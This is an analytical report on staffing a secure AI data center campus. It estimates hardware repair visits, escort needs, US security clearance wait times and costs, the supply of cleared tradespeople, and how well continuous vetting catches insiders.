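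Many faults never reach a technician. Most servers first go through automated testing and repair, and only those that software can't fix go to a person, according to *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator paper with two co-authors at Meta. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence on a cluster of thousands of AI chips: a software reboot, then a power cycle, then a handoff to the vendor. Each repaired machine must then pass a test lasting at least two hours.

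Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the share of failures that need a person at the rack. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a 256-chip study, where a restart could fix 73 percent. The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and a reset usually doesn't require anyone at the rack.

Failure rates are better documented. The usual reference is Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, which reports 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failure events in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 chips in South Korea in late 2025. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, and puts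 the rate for 100,000 chips at one failure every 18 minutes. The highest rate per chip is in Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025), which records 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 chips of a type that had recently entered service.

| Cluster | Failures per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 10 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 17 |
| Lablup, 504 B200 chips | 22 |
| Meta, figure for 100,000 chips | 29 |
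| Microsoft, early-life chips | About 126 |

The first row assumes eight chips per server. Meta's figure for 100,000 chips is almost three times its rate for 32,000. Newer machines or faults that appear only at the larger scale might explain the gap. Newer chips are not always more reliable. *Leto* cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

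### Repair visits per day

The number of hands-on repairs per day is the number of chips times the yearly rate of faults that need hands-on work, divided by 365. Epoch AI puts Abilene's computing power at about 1,019,000 H100 chips. If each of the newer chips installed there does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site has about 408,000 of them, and each uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. One gigawatt would then supply 500,000 chips in 62,500 eight-chip servers.

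The low case starts from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or 144 a day across the campus. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions by cause, and about 55 percent involved physical parts of the server, such as memory, drives and the chips themselves. Many of those faults would clear after a reset or a firmware fix. If one in four of them needs a technician, the campus has about 20 server repairs a day, or 1.4 a year per 100 chips. Lablup's data give a similar number. Most of the error codes on its B200 cluster were for faults fixed by a restart or reset, and the company describes one chip that staff had to replace. Scaled to the campus, that is 18 replacements a day. One replacement is very weak evidence, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

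The high case scales one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips to 400 failures a day on 500,000 chips. If a restart fixes only the ByteDance share of 22.7 percent and the rest need hands-on repair, 309 faults a day remain, or about 23 per 100 chips per year. Two rounds of repair for each fault would require 618 visits a day.

Estimates of network repairs vary even more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their rack switches and 0.051 percent of the switches failed each month. With one link per chip, that is about 10 visits a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that assumes each link lasts five years on average, which would mean 274 visits a day. Both totals leave out the links between switches.

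Cooling rarely stops a training job, and it caused only two of Meta's 678 interruptions. But the pumps, filters and hoses at the racks need routine service, as do the power units. There are no published visit rates, so the table is based on the assumption that 1,000 cooling units each need two to 12 visits a year and 2,000 power units each need one to four.

| Work inside the halls | Low case, visits per day | High case, visits per day |
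|---|---|---|
| Servers and AI chips | 20 | 618 |
| Network links and rack switches | 10 | 274 |
| Cooling at the racks | 5 | 33 |
| Power at the racks | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 40 | 947 |

The low case of 20 new repairs a day looks optimistic. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM. If those are rates per eight-chip server, they imply 41 to 103 server faults a day at this campus, and many of IBM's failures needed the vendor's help. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that in a production cluster of 2,880 chips, an average of 3.83 percent of the eight-chip servers were faulty at any moment over 160 days. The same share here would be about 2,400 servers. To produce a backlog that large, each faulty server would have to stay broken for about four months at 20 new repairs a day, or about eight days at 309.

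But the high case of 947 visits a day doesn't fit the announced jobs. If a visit takes two hours and a technician manages three in a shift, the 180 technicians assumed earlier could make about 385 visits a day, even if they did nothing else. A campus with 947 visits a day would need far more technicians than companies are announcing, unless contractors not counted in the job totals make many of the visits. A few hundred visits a day is probably the best guess for a settled campus.

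New hardware fails more often at first. At Microsoft's early rate, 500,000 chips would have about 1,700 disruptions a day, though a campus never installs all its chips at once. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI set up two clusters for its open language models, its engineers found badly seated cables and other faults during a trial period and called close work with the hardware vendors indispensable. An owner can let vendors come and go freely by keeping the weights out of the hall until the failure rate settles. The new machines can't do guarded work for those weeks, but they can do less sensitive work.

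### Escort posts

The number of escorts depends on how many of these visits outsiders make. The table uses the same two eight-hour shifts, seven days a week, and three visits per technician per shift. Each outside technician has a separate escort, since they would mostly work at different racks.

| Share of visits by outsiders | Low case: posts per shift | Low case: full-time escorts | High case: posts per shift | High case: full-time escorts |
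|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 20 | 158 | 443 |
| A quarter | 2 | 6 | 40 | 112 |
| A tenth | 1 | 3 | 16 | 45 |

These totals don't allow for leave or night calls, and a site that requires two custodians at every visit would need about twice as many. In the worst combination, the escorts would outnumber the whole permanent staff, and the cleared-core plan would lose its main advantage. At a tenth, the plan works even with the high fault rate, and an owner can decide who repairs the chips despite having little control over how often they fail.

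### Reducing the number of entries

Training permanent staff to do vendors' work is the most practical option, since cleared staff need no escort. In the high case, if outsiders make a tenth of the visits instead of all of them, the site needs about 400 fewer escorts but nearly as many extra technicians of its own. It also has to pay for training, a larger stock of parts, and contracts that let its staff open the machines without voiding the warranty. No public figures seem to exist for these costs.

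Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that the work can be taught. Google's software chose the repair in 93.9 percent of cases on H100 machines and 82.8 percent on a new type of Google chip, and left the rest to expert technicians. In a live comparison with Google's older rules, it cut average downtime by 18.3 percent on the H100 machines and 16.1 percent on the Google chip. These figures measure time, so visits may have fallen by less. Better diagnosis should still reduce repeat visits, and in the high case, getting every repair right the first time would avoid 309 of them a day.

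Outside vendors may be hard to replace on new hardware. By July 2025, Microsoft's platform was automatically restarting 97.83 percent of jobs hit by hardware failures, but how fast broken machines returned to service still depended mainly on the vendors' servicing schedules.

Batching repairs is cheaper to arrange, but if technicians enter each hall only once a week, a broken server waits an average of three and a half extra days. This leaves about 560 chips idle at any time in the low case and about 8,700 in the high case. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing. At that price, the idle chips tie up about $40 million worth of the campus in the low case and $650 million in the high case. Batching reduces the number of escorts needed only if one escort can watch several jobs at once.

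An owner could also leave failed machines where they are. Microsoft tried this with Natick, a sealed data center on the seabed. Less than 1 percent of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Microsoft credited the nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping into things. If that is right, some repair visits cause failures that require more visits, which is another reason to have fewer. But the result may not apply to racks of AI chips, which run much hotter and depend on liquid cooling.

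At the low fault rate, a campus that never repaired anything would lose about 11 percent of its servers in the first year, worth more than $4 billion. Most of that loss comes from switching off seven working chips when the eighth fails. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) proposes keeping the seven in use. Each takes on 14.3 percent more work and draws on the failed chip's share of the power, which recovers nearly all the lost speed, but the owner has to pay for heavier cables, breakers and cooling in every rack. If every fault were confined to one chip, the first-year loss would fall to about 1.4 percent, or roughly half a billion dollars. At the high fault rate it would be more than 20 percent, and the owner would have to send someone in to make repairs.

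Other designs are further from use. *LUMION* (2025) describes a prototype that connects spare chips by optical links when others fail, so nobody has to move hardware. The owner has to buy the spares and a new kind of server. *Oobleck* (2025) models chips that lose function in stages instead of failing at the first fault. At fault rates where a data center would have to replace more than 50 ordinary chips, the model predicts less than one processor replacement on average. Manufacturers would have to build this into the chips, so owners can't retrofit it.

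A simpler measure is to retire the worst machines. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions from large training jobs. Operators excluded some servers as a precaution, so not all of these exclusions were due to hardware faults. Still, removing 5 percent of the machines might prevent a much larger share of the visits.

Robots could do some of the hardware swaps. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a fixed mechanism, like the one in a tape library, that pulls out a cartridge of chips or storage, puts it in a quarantine box and plugs in a replacement. The quarantine box would also suit a secure site, because no technician would handle the old part inside the hall. But the design is for satellites and is still only a proposal. On Earth, it would need servers built as cartridges, and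 someone would have to enter the hall to fix the robot. The robot's software would also become a target, since anyone who controlled it could remove a drive.

The most radical proposal removes the need for quick repairs. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), by Comer (RAND) and Young, presents a design exercise on protecting an AI data center from a hostile state. They used a safety engineering method that starts with the losses the owner can't accept, then cut every process and feature the data center could do without. The result was a custom, special-purpose facility with fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what physical items may enter, and minimal staff on site. It would run intermittently and tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

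Their slides give no costs or headcounts, and nobody appears to have built such a site. The design also rules out most of what AI companies do with their chips. A chatbot service can't wait until next week for someone to replace a failed switch, and researchers who change their code every day can't use software that is locked in place. The design could suit long jobs that need no adjustment, such as running a finished model over a large batch of documents. An owner might build one hall this way for the most sensitive weights, but the rest of the campus would still need its few hundred visits a day.

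## Whether the clearance system could supply the workers

A gigawatt campus needs about 265 clearances if only a permanent core is cleared, and at least 8,000 if all the builders are. DCSA did about 569,000 investigations at the Secret and Top Secret levels in fiscal 2025, so even 8,000 looks small. The harder problems are finding a sponsor, waiting for a decision, and finding tradespeople who qualify.

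### From sponsor to access

ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, reported DCSA's latest averages for contractors in September 2026.

| Stage | Secret, days | Top Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

A company must first find a sponsor, and even then it can't request as many clearances as it likes. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a July 2026 guide for employers, cites a passage in the industrial security rule that limits requests to the minimum number of employees needed and forbids a "cache of cleared employees". A contractor with 1,000 posts to fill therefore can't clear 1,200 people to allow for those who will quit. Each subcontractor whose workers need clearances also needs a facility clearance of its own, and many electrical and piping firms have presumably never applied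 for one. According to NISPPAC, the advisory committee for cleared industry, DCSA said at the committee's March meeting that it was drafting a handbook to reduce the number of sponsorship packages it rejects from newcomers.

During initiation, the applicant fills in the questionnaire, and the employer and agency check it and send it to an investigator. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reports a rejection rate of 2.9 percent for April to June in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Rejected cases take an average of 12.5 days to fix. Builders may do worse, because many change employers and lodgings several times a year and the form asks about both.

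The investigation takes longer for Top Secret, which requires interviews as well as record checks. AI may speed up this stage. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June a DCSA official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. But the contractor averages reported three months later were still 59 and 97 days, so AI evidently hasn't reduced the typical investigation to hours.

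Adjudication, the decision on the finished file, now takes longer than the investigation at both levels. This is partly because DCSA's investigators sent adjudicators many finished files as they worked through their own backlog. In March a DCSA adviser put the resulting adjudication backlog at 3,000 cases for Top Secret and 9,000 for Secret, and expected decisions to speed up noticeably by the next quarter. The September averages of 126 and 117 days show little sign of that, although DCSA had changed its counting method in between.

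A favorable decision makes a worker eligible, but the worker must still be granted access to the particular program. Companies have complained for more than a year that this last step can be slow for sensitive compartmented information. A Pentagon official told the March meeting that an Air Force pilot had cut the time by 60 to 80 percent, recovering about $100 million a year in lost working time. Staff at a SCIF would need this access, but builders of an ordinary AI hall wouldn't.

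People who already hold clearances skip most of these stages. When one part of the Defense Department has vetted somebody, another part takes about two days to accept them, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An owner in a hurry would do far better to hire cleared electricians away from another project than to clear new ones.

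### Why the published times disagree

ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (March 2026) gave contractor times of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. Those figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases, a basis that goes back to a 2004 law, while the September figures cover all cases. The apparent sharp rise in waits over that half year may therefore not be real.

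The Performance Accountability Council calculated average investigation times for April to June on both the old basis, which left out the slowest tenth of cases, and the new one, which includes them. For High Risk cases, the category that includes Top Secret, the average was 67 days on the old basis and 82 on the new one. For Moderate Risk cases, which include Secret, it was 49 and 57. The slowest tenth of High Risk cases must therefore have averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days. The same calculation gives 129 days for Moderate Risk, though rounding in the published averages could move either result by about ten days. So if a contractor submitted 1,000 pipefitters for Secret clearances, about 100 of them might spend four months in investigation alone, a delay that a foreman would need to know about when planning crews.

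Another reason government-wide averages differ from contractor averages is that they include a very large number of military recruits, according to William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs. In October to December 2025, when both series still used the fastest 90 percent of cases, contractors waited an average of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. The government-wide averages, which Jones collected, were 205 and 92. The gap is much wider at Secret, probably because most recruits need only that level. The 92-day average mostly describes military recruits, so an AI company that planned around it would probably underestimate how long its workers would wait.

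The Energy Department's L and Q clearances use the same investigations as Secret and Top Secret, so the averages of 59 and 97 days are a rough guide to how long the investigation takes. The department then makes its own decisions, so DCSA's adjudication times don't apply. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* reports that in the first half of fiscal 2025 the department's cases at the Top Secret level took longer than those at Secret, and that decisions had become modestly faster. A developer at Oak Ridge or Savannah River would do best to ask the local security office how long its last few dozen cases took.

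### The backlog and the data behind it

DCSA's open cases peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to its acting director's testimony to Congress (Overbaugh 2026, *Overbaugh Written Statement*). The number was still just over 290,000 in September 2024, then fell to about 109,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,696 at the end of March 2026. Accounts written earlier in the year may give higher figures for 2025, because the council later lowered its numbers for past quarters by 8,000 to 32,000 cases without explaining why.

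The backlog has stopped shrinking. In the spring, the second-quarter edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported that DCSA expected the backlog to drop below 100,000 before October. By the end of June it had risen to 121,000. The council's supplement for the same quarter gives a figure of more than 152,000. Follow-up cases that began with continuous vetting alerts may explain part of the difference, but there were only 27,000 of them. The supplement also attributes the increase to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies, and ClearanceJobs reports that demand from industry has grown since February.

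None of these statistics is very reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked 42 statistics on how long clearances took at seven agencies in one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, 14 of them by at least 20 percent. GAO doesn't present these results as a government-wide error rate, but most of the errors had one cause that affected 95 percent of all clearances.

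The cause was a mistake in how DCSA picked the fastest 90 percent of cases. It should have set aside the tenth of cases that took longest from start to finish, then averaged each stage over the rest. But it also dropped the slowest tenth within each stage separately, so a case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could count toward the investigation average but not the adjudication average. At the General Services Administration, for example, the mistake lowered the reported average initiation time from 36 days to 28. It also made it look as if the Pentagon had met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

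As a result, the processing times reported to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 were too short. DCSA says it corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward, and counting every case removes the problem. GAO also found that the official count started only when the applicant submitted the form, which left out up to 15 days of filling it in and fixing mistakes. The intelligence director's office planned to start counting those days in fiscal 2026. It is unclear whether the 20 or 21 days now reported for initiation include them, so a careful planner might add two weeks.

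The computer system meant to speed up clearances is years late. The Pentagon began developing the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems NBIS is meant to replace, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony (Czyz 2026). Program officials expect to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. DCSA now aims to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027, and Czyz judged the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. Officials had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole program. Since April 2025, they had also pushed back at least 46 percent of the NBIS-related milestones in the wider reform.

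Overbaugh told the same hearing that earlier DCSA leaders had given Congress an overly optimistic account. He promised a better system by fiscal 2028, and investigations have become much faster since 2025. But given the software's record, a company that breaks ground in 2027 would be unwise to base its construction schedule on that system.

### Starting on an interim clearance

Most people in the vetting system start work before the final decision. The Performance Accountability Council puts the share at about 80 percent, though only about half of agencies reported any data. People usually start on the basis of a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and the most informative databases.

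For contractors, the equivalent is an interim clearance, which the regulations now call temporary eligibility. According to Jones, only US citizens whose files contain no adverse information that calls their eligibility into question can qualify. The clearance normally lasts no more than a year, and the holder can't appeal if the government withdraws it. An interim Secret clearance doesn't give access to Restricted Data, so it would be of limited use inside a nuclear weapons laboratory.

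Interim clearances could shorten the wait a great deal, but it is hard to say by how much because DCSA doesn't publish how many contractors get them or how long they take. Overbaugh says the agency is extending interim Secret clearances to more positions by letting automated rules approve the simple cases, which should help applicants with uneventful records.

An interim clearance is less useful to the people who most want cleared builders. At Abilene, the average builder worked the equivalent of about 42 weeks, and the average Secret clearance takes 28 weeks. A builder who started on an interim clearance when the process began would spend two-thirds of that time on site before the full check was complete. By then, other crews may have closed up the walls where that builder worked. For a repair technician who will stay for years, a few months on an interim clearance is a smaller risk, and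 the site can pair the technician with a fully cleared colleague in the meantime.

### What a clearance costs

Clearance investigations cost little compared with an AI campus. DCSA (2025) set the prices that took effect on 1 October 2026. The Pentagon's prices cover both the investigation and the decision on whether to grant a clearance.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Secret investigation (Tier 3), agencies outside the Pentagon | $455 |
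| Secret investigation and decision, Pentagon | $735 |
| Top Secret investigation (Tier 5), agencies outside the Pentagon | $5,890 |
| Top Secret investigation and decision, Pentagon | $6,240 |
| Extra interview, if the records raise a concern in a Secret case | $1,056 |
| Extra coverage abroad | $990 |
| Continuous vetting, Pentagon, per person per year | $94.80 |

The combined prices the Pentagon pays DCSA are 10 percent higher than in fiscal 2025. Priority service adds $499 to the Pentagon's price for a Top Secret case. DCSA doesn't sell priority service for Secret cases, so nobody can pay to speed up Secret clearances for a crew of pipefitters.

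The sponsoring agency, not the contractor, pays for the investigations. DCSA takes orders under agreements between agencies and, with narrow exceptions, can't start work until the agency has committed the money. An AI company therefore can't buy 8,000 investigations itself, however much money it has. An agency would have to order them, and Congress might ask why a public agency was paying to vet the builders of a private data center.

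*What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, points out that the contractor has larger costs of its own. The largest is probably waiting. If an employer kept an electrician on the payroll at $1,600 a week for the 28 weeks that a Secret clearance takes, it would spend about $45,000, or 61 times the government's bill of $735. Few construction firms would do that. Most would find the electrician other work and hope they were still available half a year later.

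Higher pay could also cost more than the investigations. Cleared workers can move between secure projects within days, so employers have to pay enough to keep them. The premium for a cleared electrician will vary by place and project. Abilene took about 20 million hours of work, so at a similar site each extra dollar an hour would add $20 million, and a five-dollar premium would add $100 million.

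### Who could do the work

The United States had about 5.4 million people eligible for classified information or a sensitive post in October 2022, according to GAO. Some 5 million of them were military personnel, civilian employees or contractors linked to the Pentagon. The total overstates the available labor because it includes serving soldiers, and because the Pentagon's records still list people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. A better guide to the number of cleared contractors is the number of people in industry enrolled in DCSA's continuous vetting, which was about 984,000 in the latest figures.

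Official counts sort people by clearance and type of employer but not by trade, so the number of cleared electricians can only be estimated. The country has roughly 800,000 electricians, and cleared contractors make up about 0.6 percent of its labor force of around 170 million. If electricians held clearances at the same rate, about 4,600 would be cleared. The true figure could be much higher, since shipyards and military bases employ many electricians, or lower, since much cleared contract work is done at a desk.

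Hiring cleared workers away from other projects can't staff a whole campus, even if the guess is off by half. If half of the 6,000 builders at the peak are electricians, an owner who wanted all 3,000 to hold clearances already would need to recruit, by that guess, about two-thirds of the cleared electricians in the country. The same 3,000 people are less than half a percent of all electricians, so there are, at least on paper, plenty of people who could be cleared.

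Nearly all of those few cleared tradespeople have jobs. The Navy's submarine builders in Connecticut and Virginia need electricians, pipefitters and welders, and so do the naval shipyards and the program to replace the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The Energy Department has been building a uranium processing plant at Oak Ridge and a plutonium plant at Savannah River, two of the places where it is offering land for AI campuses. A campus there might find more cleared tradespeople nearby than one in West Texas, but every one it hired could be a loss to the nuclear weapons program, which the same department runs. The department therefore seems very unlikely to sponsor thousands of clearances for a tenant without asking for something in return.

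People leaving the armed forces are a more promising source. Some have worked as electricians or generator mechanics, and they can remain eligible for a clearance after they leave. Hiring them also doesn't take workers away from submarine work. But few are available in any one trade and region, and a campus needs all its workers within a year or two.

The citizenship requirement further reduces the pool of workers. Roughly a quarter of construction workers in the United States were born abroad, and many of them are not citizens. They are more common in drywall and concrete work than among electricians, and more common in Texas than in most states. If 10 percent of 8,000 builders were noncitizens, an owner who insisted on clearances would have to replace 800 people, or 1,600 if the share were 20 percent. A noncitizen who wants a clearance usually has to be naturalized first, which can take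 years, so more money or faster investigators would not ease this limit.

The citizenship rule is hardest to meet for concrete and drywall crews, where it seems least useful. Most of these crews work before any secrets are on site, and the government's own domestic rules let green-card holders build a SCIF. Electricians and controls technicians, who work closer to the machines, are probably easier to replace with citizens.

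Some citizens won't want to apply. The questionnaire asks about debts, arrests and drug use, and a person with other job offers may not want to answer. Those who do apply usually succeed. The head of the Pentagon's hearings office told the March meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to NISPPAC. At that rate, about 160 of 8,000 builders would be refused. But employers tend to sponsor people they expect to pass, so a whole construction crew might be refused more often.

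### A campus with 8,000 builders

A worked case helps show which of these problems matters most. Suppose a campus has 8,000 building posts that last two years, and 30 percent of the workers leave and need replacing each year. Then:

Investigations = posts × share needing clearance × (1 + 0.3 × 2)

The table shows cases in which 10, 45 and 100 percent of the workers are cleared. At 10 percent, the owner clears only the crews who close up walls, seal cable routes and commission controls. At 45 percent, a share that matches the earlier figure of 3,600, everyone who works in the future protected area needs a clearance. At 100 percent, nobody enters the site without one. The costs are based on the Pentagon's prices and assume that none of the workers already has a clearance.

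| Share needing clearance | Posts | Investigations over two years | Cost if all are Secret | Cost if all are Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1,280 | $0.9 million | $8.0 million |
| 45% | 3,600 | 5,760 | $4.2 million | $35.9 million |
| 100% | 8,000 | 12,800 | $9.4 million | $79.9 million |

If one in five Secret applicants needed an extra interview, the cost of clearing everybody would rise from $9.4 million to about $12.1 million. Even the highest figure in the table is about 0.2 percent of the $38 billion that a gigawatt of computing costs at Abilene's prices.

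DCSA could probably absorb the investigations too. Clearing all 8,000 workers and the first year's replacements would take 10,400 investigations. That is 2.4 percent of the 426,400 Secret-level investigations the agency did in fiscal 2025, or 7.3 percent of the 142,800 at the Top Secret level. At that pace, DCSA would finish the initial 8,000 in about a week at the Secret level or about three weeks at Top Secret. If turnover were 100 percent a year instead of 30, the first-year total would rise to 16,000, still under 4 percent of the Secret workload.

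The extra cases would strain adjudication sooner. In March, the industry representatives asked DCSA to explain why 9,000 Secret cases were awaiting adjudication. If investigators finished the cases for all 8,000 builders at around the same time, that number would nearly double. If the builders needed Top Secret clearances instead, the number of Top Secret cases awaiting adjudication would rise from 3,000 to 11,000. The owner could reduce the surge by submitting the crews for clearance in stages, in the order that the site needs them.

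The delay does more damage than the cost. An owner who clears everyone can't start building for 197 days on average, and the slowest cases take much longer. Turnover then keeps posts empty. With 8,000 posts, 30% annual turnover and a 197-day wait for each replacement, an average of about 1,300 posts, or one in six, would be empty (8,000 × 0.3 × 197 ÷ 365), on a project where a late crew can hold up several others. Interim clearances that took a month would reduce that to about 200. The ban on keeping a cache of cleared workers prevents owners from clearing spare people in advance.

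Owners who clear only part of the workforce avoid most of this. If they clear 45 percent, the same formula gives about 580 workers waiting at any time, but those workers can work on the shell or the power yard until their clearances come through. The owner can also submit clearance applications for the indoor crews when the ground crews start. The site won't need electricians in the data halls until the structure is up, and if that takes seven months or more, most of them will have their clearances by then. The slowest cases will take longer, and the site would need escorts or surveillance technicians for those workers.

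Clearing everyone would strain the system more if the whole industry did it at once. Ten such campuses would need 104,000 investigations in the first year, about a quarter of DCSA's Secret workload or 73 percent of its Top Secret workload. The first 80,000 applications would raise the June backlog of 121,000 by two-thirds, and DCSA would presumably be slow to hire and train investigators for work that might end with the building boom. If the ten campuses cleared only 10 percent of their workers, they would need 10,400 investigations, as many as one campus that cleared everyone.

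### Which limit binds first

For a company that runs only its own models on its own land, the first constraint is finding an agency to sponsor its workers for clearances. An agency might treat NSPM-11's offer of help with vetting as grounds to sponsor some of the company's staff, but seems much less likely to sponsor an entire construction workforce.

If an agency agreed, the next limit on a plan to clear everyone would be the shortage of cleared tradespeople. The owner would have to get most of its workers cleared for the first time, which would cause a half-year delay at the start and leave a steady share of posts unfilled after that. The citizenship requirement makes the shortage worse, and in some trades and states it could limit hiring more than the lack of existing clearances does. Investigation capacity is the least important limit for a single campus. It would matter more only if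 many campuses applied together, and even then adjudicators might run short before investigators did.

These limits hardly affect the cleared core once it has a sponsor. Top Secret clearances for 265 permanent staff would cost about $1.7 million and add up to 0.2 percent of DCSA's yearly Top Secret workload. The owner needs only 265 citizens with the right skills and can recruit them nationwide. Construction takes far longer than the average 243-day wait for a clearance, so if the owner hires the technicians during construction, nearly all of them can be cleared before the weights arrive.

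## Whether investigations and continuous vetting catch dangerous insiders

Clearing the core staff before the weights arrive is worthwhile only if it keeps out people who would steal or sabotage. Supporters of all three staffing plans assume that some kind of vetting, by the government or the company, can do this. There is much better evidence on how vetting finds debts and arrests than on how often it stops spies.

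### What adjudicators weigh

*Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists 13 subjects that adjudicators must consider when they weigh an investigator's file. Three concern loyalty and foreign ties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The others are sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computer systems.

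No single problem disqualifies an applicant automatically. The adjudicator considers how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether it is likely to happen again, and whether someone could use it to blackmail them. The adjudicator also weighs favorable facts, under what the guidelines call the whole-person concept. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must refuse the clearance.

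Suppose a pipefitter applying for a clearance fell $30,000 into debt after a layoff. The debt raises a concern because people under financial pressure may be easier to bribe. But the pipefitter didn't cause the layoff, and a repayment plan would count in the pipefitter's favor. Deliberately leaving the debt off the form would probably hurt the pipefitter's chances more than the debt itself.

These guidelines seem better suited to finding unreliable people than hostile ones. Most people with debts or a drunk-driving arrest never spy, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably choose an agent with a clean record. The 98 percent approval rate could mean that unsuitable people rarely apply or that the process misses many of them.

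### From enrollment to action

Under the old system, the government reinvestigated cleared people only every five to ten years. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* gives the 2017 intervals as six years for Top Secret and ten for Secret, both lengthened because of backlogs. In May 2026, DCSA announced that contractors' staff no longer needed these reinvestigations. They still fill in an updated questionnaire every five years, but automated checks now run in between.

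The process starts when DCSA enrolls the worker. Enrollment depends on a link in the Pentagon's clearance database between the worker and a security office, usually the employer's. If the worker leaves and the link ends, DCSA keeps the worker enrolled for another 45 days. Builders who spend two months between secure projects could therefore drop out of the checks.

DCSA's systems check criminal, terrorism and financial databases, public records and foreign travel. Some checks run on a schedule, and others when an event triggers them. An FBI service called Rap Back can also alert the government to new criminal-record entries for people enrolled in it. ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of cleared people are enrolled, and that many of the alerts don't affect anyone's clearance.

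A record that crosses a set threshold produces an alert. According to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, an analyst then confirms that the record belongs to the right person, that it meets the threshold, and that nobody has already considered it. If the record passes these checks, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator lets the clearance stand, suspends it or revokes it. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* adds that the agency may work with the person to fix the problem, such as a debt.

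Continuous vetting can flag problems very quickly. In July 2021, DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder one day after the incident, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes what appears to be the same case and quotes DCSA's director as saying the person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

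According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA estimates that it now finds problems an average of three years earlier for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk posts. The three-year figure is plausible, because a problem that arises at a random point in a six-year cycle waits an average of three years for the next check. In a ten-year cycle the average wait would be five years, so the seven-year figure presumably allows for reinvestigations that ran late. Both estimates apply only to problems that show up in a record. The SL5 draft's rescreening every 13 to 18 months would catch problems sooner than the old system but later than automated checks.

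### Alerts without a deadline

About 984,000 contractors are enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly one in four of those enrolled. Czyz told Congress that alerts needing review rose across the government from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Jones measured the bars on a later government chart and estimated that alerts peaked at about 125,000, then fell to about 50,000 at the end of 2025. The government hasn't explained the fall.

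The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts in a quarter per 100 people enrolled in continuous vetting. An alert is "actionable" if the information is new and someone has to review it, which does not necessarily mean the person has done anything wrong. The council does not report how many alerts end in a suspended or revoked clearance, which would be a better measure of what the system achieves. The alert counts may also be unreliable, because GAO found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data it checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete.

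Resolving alerts is harder than generating them. The number of alert cases awaiting an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. At a public meeting that autumn, companies complained that they had no reliable timetable for closing an alert. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that LaToya Coleman of ManTech said open alerts had delayed employees moving to new posts or programs. Coleman asked for expected processing times and for DCSA to involve the company's security officer sooner. According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA explained that some of the people concerned have changed employers and are hard to reach. Others are still working in trusted posts while their cases stay open.

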